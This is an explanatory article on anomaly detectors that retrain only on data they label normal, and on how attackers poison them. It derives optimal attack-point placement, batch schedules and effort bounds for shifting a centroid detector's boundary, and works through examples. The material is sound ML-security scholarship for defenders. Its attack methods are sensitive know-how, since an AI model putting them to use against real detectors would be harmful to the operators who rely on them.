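# Anomaly detectors that retrain only on data they label normal: the defence and how attackers exploit it

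## How does a detector retrain on its own verdicts, and what is that meant to prevent?

An anomaly detector is a program that learns what normal data look like and flags whatever differs enough from them. Operators run such programs to find intrusions in network traffic, viruses in outgoing e-mail, trouble in wireless sensor networks and odd vibrations in jet engines. Normal data change, so the detector has to learn again from time to time, and some of the new data may come from an attacker who wants it to learn the wrong thing. Bootstrapping retraining is a simple defence against this: a new point joins the training set only if the current detector labels it normal. (The name has nothing to do with the bootstrap in statistics, a method that resamples a data set to estimate uncertainty.)

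The older way to detect intrusions was to have experts write rules describing them. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) observe in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that such rules often miss intrusions nobody has seen before. A detector that learns only from normal data needs no examples of intrusions, but it flags unusual activity, which is often harmless. Its false-positive rate is the fraction of honest data (data from ordinary use, not from an attacker) that it flags. An operator who gets too many false alarms will eventually switch the detector off.

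### The centroid detector

The centroid detector is about the simplest anomaly detector there is. It describes each event by a list of numbers, called features, so that the event becomes a point in space. Training consists of taking the mean of the n training points:

c = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

To test a new point x, the detector measures the straight-line distance from x to the mean c and compares it with a fixed radius r:

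flag x if ‖x − c‖ > r; otherwise call x normal

The normal region is a disc when the data has two features, a ball when it has three, and a hypersphere (the same shape in more dimensions) when it has more. Its surface is the decision boundary, which separates what the detector labels normal from what it flags.

An invented example uses two features, the number of messages a computer sends in an hour and the number of files attached to them. Five hours of training data give the points (2, 1), (3, 0), (3, 2), (3, 4) and (4, 3), whose mean is (3, 2). The radius is 3. An hour with five messages and three attachments lies about 2.2 from the mean, so the detector labels it normal. An hour with nine messages and ten attachments lies 10 away, so the detector flags it.

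A smaller radius catches more intrusions but raises more false alarms. In one simulation in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) set the radius so that the expected false-positive rate was at most 0.001. After that, the radius stays fixed and only the centre moves. They keep the radius fixed because operators usually set this threshold by hand after looking at the alarms, and because an attacker could corrupt a radius learned from data as well as the centre.

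A kernel function can help a spherical detector fit data that a plain sphere would not. It lets the detector measure distances as if it had first mapped the data into a space of many more dimensions, where a sphere can correspond to a quite irregular region in the original space. Barreno and colleagues still chose the plain sphere because it allows an exact analysis, and they state that it does not represent the state of the art. Exact results about it therefore apply only to it, and experiments are needed to find out whether other detectors behave the same way.

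### Why retraining gives an attacker an opening

Many learning methods assume that future data will follow the same distribution as the training data. In monitoring, this assumption fails all the time. Kloft and Laskov give two reasons: network traffic varies with the time of day, and the calls that programs make to an operating system depend on which applications are running. A detector with a frozen model would raise more and more false alarms as use of the system changed, so operators update the model regularly, in the extreme case after every data point.

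The new training data come from the live system, and often nobody can check them by hand. Kloft and Laskov compare the attacker's access to file permissions. The attacker has no "write" permission, so he cannot alter data the detector has already stored, but he does have "append" permission, because anyone who can send a request to a web server can add a point to the data its detector sees. Locking down the server does not prevent this, because the server has to accept requests from strangers.

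Poisoning means sending data chosen to corrupt what a learning system learns. Barreno and colleagues saw the same trade-off in online learning generally, where a system keeps learning while it is in use. This lets the detector follow changing conditions, but it also lets an attacker steer how the detector changes. Barreno and colleagues add that a gradual attack of this kind may be hard to notice.

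### Where the rule came from

The rule goes back to an e-mail virus detector that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built around 2005. Nelson (2010) describes the detector in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*. Anti-virus companies then took hours or days to write and distribute signatures for new viruses, and mass-mailing viruses spread faster than that. The Berkeley system monitored outgoing mail for signs that a machine on the local network was infected. It represented each message by seven features, including whether it had a binary attachment, how fast the machine was sending mail and the average number of words in recent messages.

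The first stage was an anomaly detector, a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around normal examples. The second stage, trained on each user's past mail and on known viruses, rechecked the messages that the first had flagged. The third used a machine's last ten messages to decide whether to quarantine it. On six viruses treated as new, the first stage alone wrongly flagged between 16.5 and 18.5 per cent of normal messages. The first two stages together wrongly flagged 1 per cent or less and classified about 99 per cent of all messages correctly.

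Those figures are good, but the group obtained them on viruses whose writers had never seen the detector. Nelson writes that he and his colleagues had hoped a virus could evade it only by becoming much less effective, for instance by spreading slowly, but they had no way to verify this. More importantly, they never considered that the training data might contain malicious data. He calls this an oversight and says it led to his first project on learning under attack.

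For that project, his 2005 master's thesis, he replaced the support vector machine with the centroid detector, which was easier to analyse, and gave it the bootstrapping rule. He hoped to extend the analysis to the support vector machine later, but five years on, nobody had done so. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, credit the thesis and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Joseph with the first analysis of the problem. The field stayed small for some time. In 2010 Kloft and Laskov wrote in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* that very little was known about how anomaly detectors behave under such attacks.

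### The rule, step by step

Barreno and colleagues published the rule in 2006 as a "conservative retraining strategy" and gave it its name by remarking that the classifier "bootstraps itself". It runs as follows:

1. Compute the mean of the initial training data and fix the radius.
2. When a new point arrives, test it against the current decision boundary.
3. If the detector calls the point normal, add it to the training set. If the detector flags it, discard it.
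4. Recompute the mean from the enlarged training set, which shifts the boundary.
5. Test the next points against the new boundary, and so on.

The detector may collect a batch of accepted points and recompute the mean once for all of them, instead of retraining after each point. Nelson's version never removes a point from the training set.

In the invented e-mail example, the detector adds the hour with five messages and three attachments to its training set, which moves the mean from (3, 2) to about (3.3, 2.2). It leaves out the flagged hour. Adding that one hour instead would have moved the mean to (4, 3.3), a shift of more than half the radius.

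The stated purpose of the rule is to keep arbitrary data out of the training set, and a line of algebra gives its exact effect. If the training set holds n points with mean c, adding a point x produces the new mean

c + (x − c) / (n + 1)

Adding a point x to n training points moves their centre towards x by the distance between x and the centre, divided by n + 1. Without a filter, that distance has no limit. Suppose the detector has 1,000 training points and an attacker sends one point 500 radii from the centre. The centre moves by 500/1,001 of a radius, or about half a radius. The filter rejects any point more than one radius from the centre, so a single point can shift the centre by at most 1/1,001 of a radius, 500 times less than in the unfiltered example.

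Without the filter, an attacker can move the centre by more than half a radius, because he can place his point farther out than 500 radii. Suppose the target point, a malicious input that the detector flags at first and that he wants it to accept eventually, lies three radii from the centre. The centre then has to move two radii towards it, and one unfiltered point 2,002 radii out in the same direction is enough to move it that far. The shift also leaves all the honest data that used to sit well inside the boundary outside it, so the detector flags everyone else's normal inputs. A faulty sensor or a garbled log entry could do the same damage without an attacker.

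How extreme a point an attacker can submit depends on the features. A yes-or-no feature, such as whether a message contains HTML, has no extreme values to exploit. But the average number of words per message has no natural ceiling, so one very long e-mail could be an extreme outlier. With bootstrapping retraining, the operator doesn't have to work out a limit for each feature, because the detector excludes points that are too far out in any direction.

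The defence limits the influence of each point but not their combined influence, so a long run of accepted points can add up to a large shift.

The rule also has two weaknesses that need no attacker. First, it relies on a clean start, so Kloft and Laskov assume that the initial centre comes from purely honest data. If the first training set contained malicious data, the detector might go on accepting more of the same. Second, it cannot distinguish a sudden honest change from a hostile one. Suppose an office installs a backup program on Monday, and its machines start producing traffic far outside the boundary. The detector flags and discards this traffic, so the points that would move the boundary never reach the training set. If the rest of the traffic stays the same, this will continue until somebody retrains the detector by hand. Slow change doesn't cause this problem, because each day's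 new data still lie mostly within the old boundary.

### Which attacks the rule addresses

The 2006 paper also contains a classification of attacks on learning systems that later work has kept using. One distinction concerns what the attacker touches. A causative attack alters the training, by way of the data that the system learns from. An exploratory attack leaves the training alone and looks for mistakes in the finished model. The other distinction concerns what the attacker wants. An integrity attack gets malicious input accepted as normal. An availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless, and its operator may turn it off. (The paper also separates attacks aimed at one particular input from attacks that will settle for any of a broad class.)

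Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, illustrate the four combinations with a spam filter:

| | Get malicious input accepted (integrity) | Make the filter unusable (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the training (causative) | Send harmless messages built from the words of a planned spam, so that the filter learns to pass it | Send spam padded with everyday words, so that the filter learns to block ordinary mail |
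| Attack the finished model (exploratory) | Disguise the spam until the filter misses it | Flood the victim's inbox |

The example for the first cell is a sales pitch for watches. The spammer rearranges its words into an innocent sentence about being careful what one buys. A filter that only counts words cannot tell the two apart, so training on the innocent sentence makes it more likely to accept the pitch.

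Bootstrapping retraining defends only against the attacks in the upper row. If an intruder disguises an intrusion well enough to fall inside the boundary, the detector still accepts it and then trains on it. If an attacker sends junk to set off alarms, the rule keeps the junk out of the training set, but the alarms still go off. Within the upper row, the rule stops the crude version of both attacks, in which one extreme point moves the centre a long way. It doesn't rule out a gradual integrity attack, in which the attacker sends points that the detector accepts and so moves the boundary until it includes the target point. Nelson's analysis and that of Kloft and Laskov both concern this case.

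### What the attacker knows

Barreno and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the algorithm, the features and the current position of the centre. They also let him supply every point that arrives after the attack begins.

Computer security normally assumes that the attacker knows the algorithm. This follows from Kerckhoffs' principle, which Auguste Kerckhoffs formulated for ciphers in 1883 and which Nelson describes as a warning against unrealistic expectations of secrecy. A secret stops protecting a system once it leaks, and a program that many organisations run is hard to keep secret.

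Knowing the exact state of the detector is a stronger assumption, since the attacker cannot simply read the training data. Kloft and Laskov argue that he hardly needs to, because if he can listen to the traffic of the protected application, he can collect roughly the same honest data and compute roughly the same mean. Barreno and colleagues note that an attacker can also learn from a response such as "request denied" which side of the boundary his point fell on. If he already knows the type of detector, a few well-chosen probes may be enough. He doesn't need great precision either, because a point placed at nine tenths of the radius, to be safe, still moves the centre nine tenths as far as a point on the boundary.

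Overestimating the attacker can give the operator a guarantee, because if an attacker who knows everything needs an impractical number of points, one who knows less does too. A finding that the all-knowing attacker needs only a few points is weaker evidence, because real attackers may lack something he has. Nelson warns that studying an attacker without limits reveals little about realistic ones and can make the prospects for learning systems look needlessly bleak. He recommends considering several levels of attacker, including the worst case. Of the assumptions in the 2006 model, complete control of the incoming data is the hardest to defend, since a detector in use normally keeps receiving legitimate data throughout an attack.

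## How can data the detector accepts still move its boundary?

The argument for bootstrapping retraining looks like a proof by induction. If the first training set is clean and the detector admits only normal points, the set stays clean after every retraining.

The argument fails because it uses "normal" in two senses. The operator means data from ordinary use, but the detector can only measure whether a point lies within one radius of the current centre, and an attacker can build a point that does. Retraining on such a point moves the centre slightly, and the boundary moves with it, so a point that the detector flagged yesterday may pass today.

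The rule's actual guarantee is narrower than a clean training set. Write c₀ for the first centre and cᵢ for the centre at the moment when a new point xᵢ arrives. Every point that gets in satisfies

‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖ ≤ r

but the rule puts no limit on ‖xᵢ − c₀‖. If the detector went on testing newcomers against the first centre, all its training data would lie inside one fixed ball. The mean would lie in that ball too, so the centre could never travel more than one radius. Such a detector could hardly follow honest change either. Bootstrapping retraining tests against the current centre, so each accepted point helps to set the test for the next one.

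Nothing outside this loop checks the detector's decisions. No person labels the points it accepts, and an attack point that passes raises no alarm for anyone to investigate. The detector then trains on that point, which makes it more likely to accept similar ones.

### The best place for an attack point

An attacker who wants the detector to accept a particular target point must choose where to place each attack point. The detector discards anything outside the boundary, so any useful attack point has the form x = c + b, where c is the centre and b is a vector no longer than the radius r. Adding x to n training points moves the centre from c to c + b / (n + 1).

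Let a be the vector of length one that points from the centre towards the target point, and let θ be the angle between b and a. The part of the shift that goes towards the target is

(b · a) / (n + 1) = ‖b‖ cos θ / (n + 1)

The length ‖b‖ is at most r and cos θ is at most 1. Both reach their maximum only when b has full length and points straight at the target, that is, when b = ra. The best attack point is therefore

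x = c + ra

A point placed where the line from the centre to the target point crosses the decision boundary moves the centre by r / (n + 1).

Kloft and Laskov prove this using the displacement D, the distance that the centre has moved towards the target, measured in radii:

D = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r

Each ideally placed point adds 1 / (n + 1) to D, where n is the number of training points already in the set. If the detector keeps all its data and retrains after every point, the largest possible step depends only on how many points the set holds, not on where the centre is. Taking a smaller step now can't make a later one bigger, so the attacker's best plan for the whole attack is to take the largest step each time. Barreno and colleagues point out that retraining in batches makes planning harder, because the attacker must decide how many points to add in each batch, and points added early make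 the centre harder to move later.

The attacker doesn't need to aim precisely. A point on the boundary that is 20 degrees off the intended direction still gives 94 per cent of the best possible progress, and one 60 degrees off gives half. Only a point more than 90 degrees off moves the centre back.

### Three rounds in two dimensions

The invented e-mail detector used earlier has five training points and a radius of 3 centred on their mean, (3, 2). In this example, the message and attachment counts can be fractional, as averages over a longer period would be. The attacker wants the detector to accept (5.4, 5.2), which it flags at first because the point lies 4 from the centre. The direction from the centre to this target is (0.6, 0.8).

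The attacker's first point is (3, 2) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 4.4), exactly on the boundary. The detector accepts it and now has six training points, so the centre moves by 3/6 = 0.5 to (3.3, 2.4). He repeats the calculation from the new centre, which moves by 3/7 and then 3/8 in the next two steps.

| Round | Attack point | Its distance from the original centre | New centre | Target's distance from the new centre |
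|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4.8, 4.4) | 3.00 | (3.30, 2.40) | 3.50 |
| 2 | (5.1, 4.8) | 3.50 | (3.56, 2.74) | 3.07 |
| 3 | (5.36, 5.14) | 3.93 | (3.78, 3.04) | 2.70 |

After the third round the target lies inside the boundary. The centre has moved 1.3, or 0.43 radii.

The original detector would have flagged and discarded the attack points of rounds 2 and 3, since both lie more than 3 from (3, 2). The detector accepted them only because retraining on earlier attack points had moved its boundary.

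Suppose the operator becomes suspicious and runs the current detector over the training set. All three attack points pass, at distances of 1.7, 2.2 and 2.6 from the new centre. The detector flags only (3, 0), a legitimate hour from the original data, which is now 3.1 from the centre. An audit that relies on the current detector would therefore keep the attack points and discard a legitimate record.

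The steps are unrealistically large because there are only five training points. With a thousand, they would be much smaller, but the geometry would be the same.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to know roughly where the boundary is and track it as it moves. If he supplies all the new data, he can calculate each new centre from the last, but if honest data arrive between his points, he has to estimate the centre and leave a margin for error.

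Barreno and colleagues discuss several ways to make this harder, and describe most of them as speculative. An operator can hide which features the detector uses, though this may be realistic only for a system with few installations. Training a separate detector at each site prevents an attacker from practising on a public copy, but each detector then learns from less data. Randomizing the boundary's position makes the attacker do more work, but also makes the detector err more often on everyone else's data. Probing may give the attacker away, since many inputs close to the boundary form a cluster that a separate program could look for. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of boundary the detector uses may need a number of probes proportional to the size of the input space.

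The attacker must also be able to build real inputs with the features he wants. In the proof he picks a point in feature space, but in practice he can only send e-mails or web requests. Kloft and Laskov ran into this problem when they attacked a detector for web traffic. It had one feature for each possible sequence of three bytes, about 16.8 million in all. Neighbouring sequences in a request overlap by two bytes, so many combinations of features correspond to no request. Finding the request closest to a given combination is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

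It is difficult to build an input that lands exactly on the ideal point, but an attacker can approximate it by joining real requests together in suitable proportions. To keep the server from reporting an error, the attacker can put this material in the body of a request that needs no body, or in extra headers that the server ignores. The attack still worked with these approximations, but the centre moved about half as fast as in the theoretical calculation, and the joined requests can grow long enough to attract attention.

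Attackers may have less freedom to manipulate physical measurements. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, cite earlier work showing that realistic changes to a plant's readings have to respect the physics of the process. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) describes poisoning attacks on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce normal readings and flags those it reproduces poorly. On data from a water-treatment testbed, the attacks failed for all ten relevant malicious events. This is encouraging for plant operators, but the result comes from a different kind of detector and a single data set, so it doesn't show that such attacks would fail on industrial systems in general.

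Finally, the attacker needs several retrainings to move the boundary far. The new centre is an average of the old centre and points at most one radius from it, so one retraining moves it by less than one radius, however many points he sends. Barreno and colleagues show that T retrainings can move the centre at most T radii. In the e-mail example, the hour with nine messages and ten attachments lies 10 from the centre. For the detector to accept that hour, the centre would have to move 7 towards it, or 2⅓ radii, which takes at least three retrainings.

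An operator who retrains once a month would therefore make the attacker wait for the third monthly update, by which time someone may have fixed the weakness he meant to exploit. Retraining this rarely also slows the detector's response to legitimate changes in the data. The number of points the attacker needs depends heavily on whether the detector ever discards old data.

### A contaminated start

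The induction also has to start from a clean training set, which operators of live systems often can't obtain. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) argue that most realistic data sets already contain attacks and are too large to clean by hand. Collecting more data doesn't solve this, because a longer recording is more likely to include an attack. A detector trained on data that contains an attack may miss later attacks of the same or a closely related kind.

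The effect can be large. When Cretu and colleagues removed suspicious traffic before training, the average detection rate rose about fivefold. A detection rate can't exceed 100%, so the average before cleaning can't have been much above 20%.

Ozbek and colleagues tested how much this depends on the type of detector. They trained 11 detectors on normal data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed, a standard benchmark. In some runs they added attack records as if they were normal, in amounts equal to between 1 and 10 per cent of the clean training set. Such records could get in through missing labels, badly aligned time windows or careless merging of files. Detectors that judge a point by its distance from other points, or by how densely data surround it, suffered most. Others stayed fairly stable, including one based on principal component analysis, which models the main directions in which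 the data vary. A detector's performance after clean training did not predict how well it withstood contamination.

This is probably because a few malicious records can make their own neighbourhood look well populated, but are diluted in a summary of the whole data set. However, none of the 11 detectors was a plain centroid detector. Each run also trained the detector only once, so the results measure the initial damage, before the detector retrains on data it has labelled normal.

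Bootstrapping retraining can make that initial damage last. In an invented example, one type of malicious traffic always lies 1.1 radii from the mean of the honest data. A detector first trained on clean data flags and discards this traffic, so the centre stays where it was. If the same traffic made up a tenth of the first training set, the centre would start 0.11 radii closer to it, and the traffic would lie 0.99 radii away, just inside the boundary. The detector would then accept each new example and train on it. As long as the mixture of incoming traffic stayed the same and the detector kept accepting the honest data, retraining would not move the centre back.

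The two detectors follow the same rule and receive the same traffic from then on, but the first permanently flags the malicious type and the second permanently accepts it. If malicious traffic later grew to three tenths of the training data, the second detector's centre would move to 0.33 radii and its boundary would reach traffic 1.33 radii out, without anyone having calculated where to place a point. Discarding old data wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because newly accepted points of the same type can replace the malicious points that drop out.

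Malicious data in the initial training set matters less when it lies far from the honest data. If it makes up a tenth of the set, the centroid detector still flags similar malicious traffic that lies more than about 1.11 radii from the honest mean. Retraining on accepted data then gradually reduces the contamination, provided the detector adds enough honest data or eventually discards the original malicious points.

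### A boundary that shrinks without an attacker

So far the radius has stayed fixed, but a detector can also recalculate it from the data it has accepted, since the spread of normal data can change as well as its centre. The accepted data lack the extremes that the detector has just removed, so they are less spread out than honest data really are. The next radius is therefore smaller, and the detector removes still more.

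The following figures are an original calculation, not a published experiment. Honest data have a single feature that follows the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In each round the detector receives a large fresh batch, accepts every point within two estimated standard deviations of the mean, and then re-estimates the standard deviation from the accepted points alone. If the cut-off is at distance k from the mean, the accepted data have variance

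1 − 2kφ(k) / (2Φ(k) − 1)

where φ(k) is the height of the bell curve at k and Φ(k) is the share of the data below k. The mean stays at 0 because the detector trims both sides equally.

| Retrainings | Estimated standard deviation | Cut-off | Honest data flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.76 | 7.9% |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.64 | 10.0% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 1.58 | 11.5% |
| Many | 0.73 | 1.45 | 14.7% |

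The false-positive rate more than triples even though the honest data never change and nobody attacks. A looser cut-off does much less harm, and at three estimated standard deviations the rate rises only from 0.27 to 0.31 per cent. With a cut-off below about 1.73 estimated standard deviations (the square root of 3), the estimated standard deviation keeps shrinking towards zero, and the detector eventually flags nearly everything. At a cut-off of 1.5, the estimate falls by at least 13 per cent in every round.

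Some detectors set the cut-off so that a fixed percentage of the training data falls outside. If such a detector keeps retraining on the data it accepts, its boundary never stops tightening, because each round trims the same percentage from what the last one left. At 4.6 per cent per round, it would flag about 40 per cent of honest data after ten refits. At 0.1 per cent, it would flag about 1.1 per cent, eleven times the intended rate.

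An attacker can push a refitted cut-off the other way by adding points just inside both edges. These points make the accepted data look more spread out than they are, which widens the boundary in both directions. Keeping the radius fixed, as Kloft and Laskov do, removes both problems, but the centre can still move.

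## How much effort does the attack take if old data are never discarded?

An attacker who sends only points that the detector accepts can move its centre any distance, given enough points and enough retrainings. Nelson and Joseph found that if the detector keeps everything it has ever accepted, the number of points the attacker needs grows exponentially with the distance.

Their detector starts with n honest points and a fixed radius, and it never removes a point. The attacker always knows the detector's state and supplies every new point once the attack starts. Nelson places the target point D radii outside the original boundary, which is D + 1 radii from the original centre, so the attacker succeeds once the centre has moved D radii towards the target.

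### One point at a time

Kloft and Laskov give a short proof for a detector that retrains after every point. If the attacker places every point ideally, the first adds 1/(n + 1) to the displacement, the second adds 1/(n + 2), and so on. After m attack points

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + m)

This is a stretch of the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, whose first k terms add up to ln k plus a remainder. The remainder shrinks as k grows (towards about 0.577). D is the sum of the first n + m terms minus the sum of the first n terms, and the longer sum has the smaller remainder. Leaving out both remainders can therefore only make the difference look bigger:

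D ≤ ln(n + m) − ln(n) = ln(1 + m/n)

Solving for m gives the attacker's minimum effort:

m ≥ n(e^D − 1)

(The recursion printed in the paper has a denominator that is one too small, but the sum that Kloft and Laskov derive from it is correct.)

The effort grows exponentially with distance because each attack point stays in the training set and makes the centre harder to move. With 1,000 initial points, the first attack point moves the centre by 1/1,001 of a radius. After the centre has moved one radius, the set holds about 2,718 points. After three radii it holds about 20,000, so each new point moves the centre about a twentieth as far as the first did. Each further radius multiplies the size of the training set by e, or about 2.7.

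The logarithm is a very good approximation unless n is tiny. For n = 1,000, it overstates the displacement by less than 0.0005 radii. In the invented e-mail example, the detector had only five training points and the attacker's target was a third of a radius outside the boundary. The formula gives a minimum of 1.98 points for that case, so two should be enough, but the attacker needed three.

An attacker who places points imperfectly needs many more of them against this detector. Suppose each attack point moves the centre only half as far as an ideal one, roughly the loss Kloft and Laskov measured when they had to build their points out of real web requests. The displacement is then at most half of ln(1 + m/n), so moving the centre D radii takes at least n(e^(2D) − 1) points. With n = 1,000, moving it one radius takes about 6,389 points instead of 1,718, and moving it three radii takes about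 402,000 instead of 19,086. Kloft and Laskov describe the loss from imperfect points as a moderate constant factor, which is true of the size of each step, but when the detector never discards data, halving each step doubles the exponent in the number of points needed.

### Fewer retrainings than points

Many detectors retrain on a schedule, for example every night. The boundary stays fixed between retrainings, so the attacker does best to place every point in a batch at the same spot. If the training set holds S points and the attacker adds b points there, the centre moves by b/(S + b) radii.

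If the detector retrains only once, m attack points added to n honest ones move the centre by m/(n + m) radii. This is always less than one radius. For example, a million attack points added to 1,000 honest ones would move the centre 0.999 radii.

With two or more retrainings, the attacker has to decide how to divide his points. Suppose the detector starts with 1,000 points, he has 3,000 to spend, and there will be two retrainings:

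| First batch | Second batch | First move | Second move | Total displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.750 | 0 | 0.750 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.667 | 0.250 | 0.917 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.600 | 0.375 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 500 | 2,500 | 0.333 | 0.625 | 0.958 |

The best plan doubles the set at each retraining, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000, and moves the centre equally far both times. A larger first batch would move the centre further in the first retraining, but it would also enlarge the set and make the centre harder to move in the second. A very small first batch would add too little data while the set is small and the centre is easiest to move.

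Nelson found the general solution by treating the question as a puzzle about stacking blocks over the edge of a cliff. Each batch is a block two radii long, whose weight is the number of points in the batch. The first batch is the top block, and later batches go underneath. The n honest points are a weight on the outer tip of the top block. The stack balances as long as the centre of gravity of everything above each edge lies no farther out than that edge.

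The outer tip represents the detector's original centre. The middle of the top block lies one radius inwards from the tip, just as the first batch of attack points lies one radius from the original centre. The common centre of gravity of the weight and the top block therefore represents the detector's centre after the first retraining. The outer edge of the second block goes directly under that point, so that block's middle is one radius farther in, and the same pattern continues down the stack. When the last block balances on the cliff edge, the tip's overhang equals the total distance the attacker has moved the centre, so the attacker does best by choosing the weights that give the longest overhang.

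In the usual version of the puzzle, the blocks have equal weight and nothing sits on the tip. The overhang, in half-lengths of a block, is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. Four blocks give an overhang of one block length, but two block lengths take 31. The overhang has no upper limit, but each further block length takes far more blocks than the one before. Equal blocks correspond to retraining after every point. The attacker's version is harder because the n honest points put a heavy weight on the tip, the worst possible place.

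To find the best weights for T blocks, write M₀ = n for the original size of the training set and Mₜ for its size after retraining number t. The retraining moves the centre by the share of the set that is new, which is 1 − Mₜ₋₁/Mₜ. Adding up the moves gives

D = T − (M₀/M₁ + M₁/M₂ + … + Mₜ₋₁/Mₜ), with the last term at t = T

The attacker wants the sum in brackets to be as small as possible. However he divides his points, multiplying all the ratios together gives n/(n + m), since everything in between cancels. Positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are all equal. The best schedule is therefore geometric, with the training set growing by the same factor at every retraining:

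Mₜ = n^((T − t)/T) · (n + m)^(t/T)

Each retraining then moves the centre by D/T, and the total effort is

m ≥ n[(1 − D/T)^(−T) − 1]

(Nelson's printed version divides D by the radius, although he already defines D in radii.) The best schedule usually uses fractions of a point, so an attacker who has to send whole points may need slightly more than this.

With n = 1,000 and ten retrainings, to move the centre one radius the attacker should send about 111 points in the first batch and make each later batch a ninth larger than the one before, so the last has about 287. To move it three radii, he starts with 429 points and ends with more than 10,000.

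As T grows, the bound falls towards n(e^D − 1), the result for one point at a time. Spreading the attack over more retrainings therefore saves the attacker points, but the number needed still grows exponentially with D. The bound rises without limit as D approaches T, because each retraining moves the centre by less than one radius. Moving the centre three radii is impossible in three retrainings and takes 255,000 points in four.

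### What the bound amounts to for 1,000 training points

The two formulas give the following minimum numbers of attack points for a detector that starts with 1,000 honest ones:

| Displacement needed (radii) | Retraining after every point | 100 retrainings | 10 retrainings | 1 retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 197 | 197 | 199 | 220 |
| 0.5 | 649 | 651 | 670 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,732 | 1,868 | impossible |
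| 2 | 6,389 | 6,540 | 8,313 | impossible |
| 3 | 19,086 | 20,029 | 34,401 | impossible |
| 5 | 147,413 | 167,904 | 1,023,000 | impossible |

These figures are rounded, and the exact requirement is sometimes slightly higher. Adding up the actual steps for three radii comes to 19,096 points, ten more than the formula gives.

An attack that takes exponential effort can still be practical. In cryptography, adding one bit to a key doubles the work of guessing it, so the defender can easily put the attack beyond any computer. Here the effort grows exponentially with the distance to the target, which the operator controls only in part, and only proportionally with the number of training points. A program that sends ten web requests a second could deliver 19,086 of them in about 32 minutes, and the whole attack would take that long if the detector retrained after every request.

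The same number is a serious obstacle when the attacker can't make data arrive faster. The invented e-mail detector receives only one point per hour. If it had 1,000 training points, an attacker in control of the monitored computer would need about 72 days to move the centre one radius, and over two years to move it three. The protection the bound gives therefore depends on how fast points can arrive and how hard each one is to make.

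Limiting the number of retrainings mainly slows the attack rather than increasing the effort it takes. Retraining only 100 times, instead of after every point, raises the effort needed for a shift of three radii by about 5 per cent. Retraining only ten times raises it by 80 per cent, but for a shift of one radius the increase is only about 9 per cent.

The operator can influence D through the radius, because the displacement is measured in radii. Barreno and colleagues point out that a tightly fitted sphere is more robust for this reason. Suppose the target lies four units from the centre. With a radius of two units, the centre has to move one radius, which takes 1,718 points. With a radius of one unit, it has to move three radii, which takes 19,086. Halving the radius therefore means the attacker needs about eleven times as many points, but the smaller sphere also flags more legitimate data.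 How much more depends on how that data is spread out.

### Targets just outside the boundary

For small D, e^D − 1 is close to D, so the number of points the attacker needs grows almost linearly with D. At D = 0.18, a straight line would give 180 points and the exponential gives 197. At D = 0.05, the figures are 50 and 51. In this range, the exponential adds very little to the attacker's effort. Limiting the number of retrainings also adds very little, since a single batch of 220 points is enough to move the centre 0.18 radii.

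Only a large number of honest points can still make such an attack laborious. With 100,000 of them instead of 1,000, a displacement of 0.18 takes about 19,700 attack points. How much the bound should reassure an operator therefore depends on how close real attacks lie to the boundary, which has to be measured, as Kloft and Laskov did with exploits in web traffic.

Barreno and colleagues recognised that nearby targets matter, and that the main formula in their 2006 paper gives no useful protection against them. It reads

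m ≥ ((T − 1)/(T − D))^(T − 1)

When D is at most 1, the fraction is at most 1, so the formula requires no more than a single attack point.

This is because the formula assumes no initial data. The detector has a centre and a radius when the attack starts, but no legitimate points to hold the centre in place. At the first retraining, the centre jumps to the mean of the attack points, one radius away, whether the attacker has sent one point or a thousand. After that, only the attacker's own earlier points slow the centre's movement. With unlimited retrainings, the formula falls to e^(D − 1), where the 1 is subtracted because of that first jump.

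If this detector starts with no data and retrains after every attack point, the attacker moves its centre by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … radii, which exceeds three radii after eleven points. With 1,000 honest points already in the training data, he would need about 19,000 attack points to move the centre the same distance.

The bound given by Barreno and colleagues falls towards a limit as the number of retrainings, T, grows. For three radii, the bound is 27 points with four retrainings, 9.6 with ten and 7.5 with a hundred, and the limit is 7.4. Once T is large, the excess over the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, much more slowly than the exponential decrease they describe. They corrected the more important weakness in the same paper by adding the initial data, which gives n(e^D − 1). They also suggested adding honest data at every retraining, to cover an attacker who controls only part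 of the stream.

### The same bound applies to honest change

Nelson called the result positive and saw it as evidence that a trimmed mean, an average that leaves out extreme values, is hard to poison if it keeps accumulating data. For the centroid detector, no choice of attack points can beat the bound as long as the detector starts with n honest points, keeps its radius fixed and discards nothing.

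Any m accepted points, whether from an attacker or from honest users, can move the centre by at most ln(1 + m/n) radii. Honest users are not trying to move it, so their data will usually move it much less. Nelson noted that the detector adapts less and less to ordinary change as data accumulate, and that this makes it considerably less useful.

A detector that never discards data adapts more slowly the longer it has run. Suppose a detector has been running for a year at a constant rate of traffic when normal behaviour shifts by half a radius and stays there, and that the detector accepts all the new data. If n is the number of points from the first year, then after k new points the centre has covered k/(n + k) of the shift. Covering half of it takes another year, and covering nine tenths takes nine years. If the same shift had happened after only a week, covering nine tenths would have taken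 nine weeks.

In practice it could be worse, because the detector discards new honest data outside the old boundary, and those points would have moved the centre farthest.

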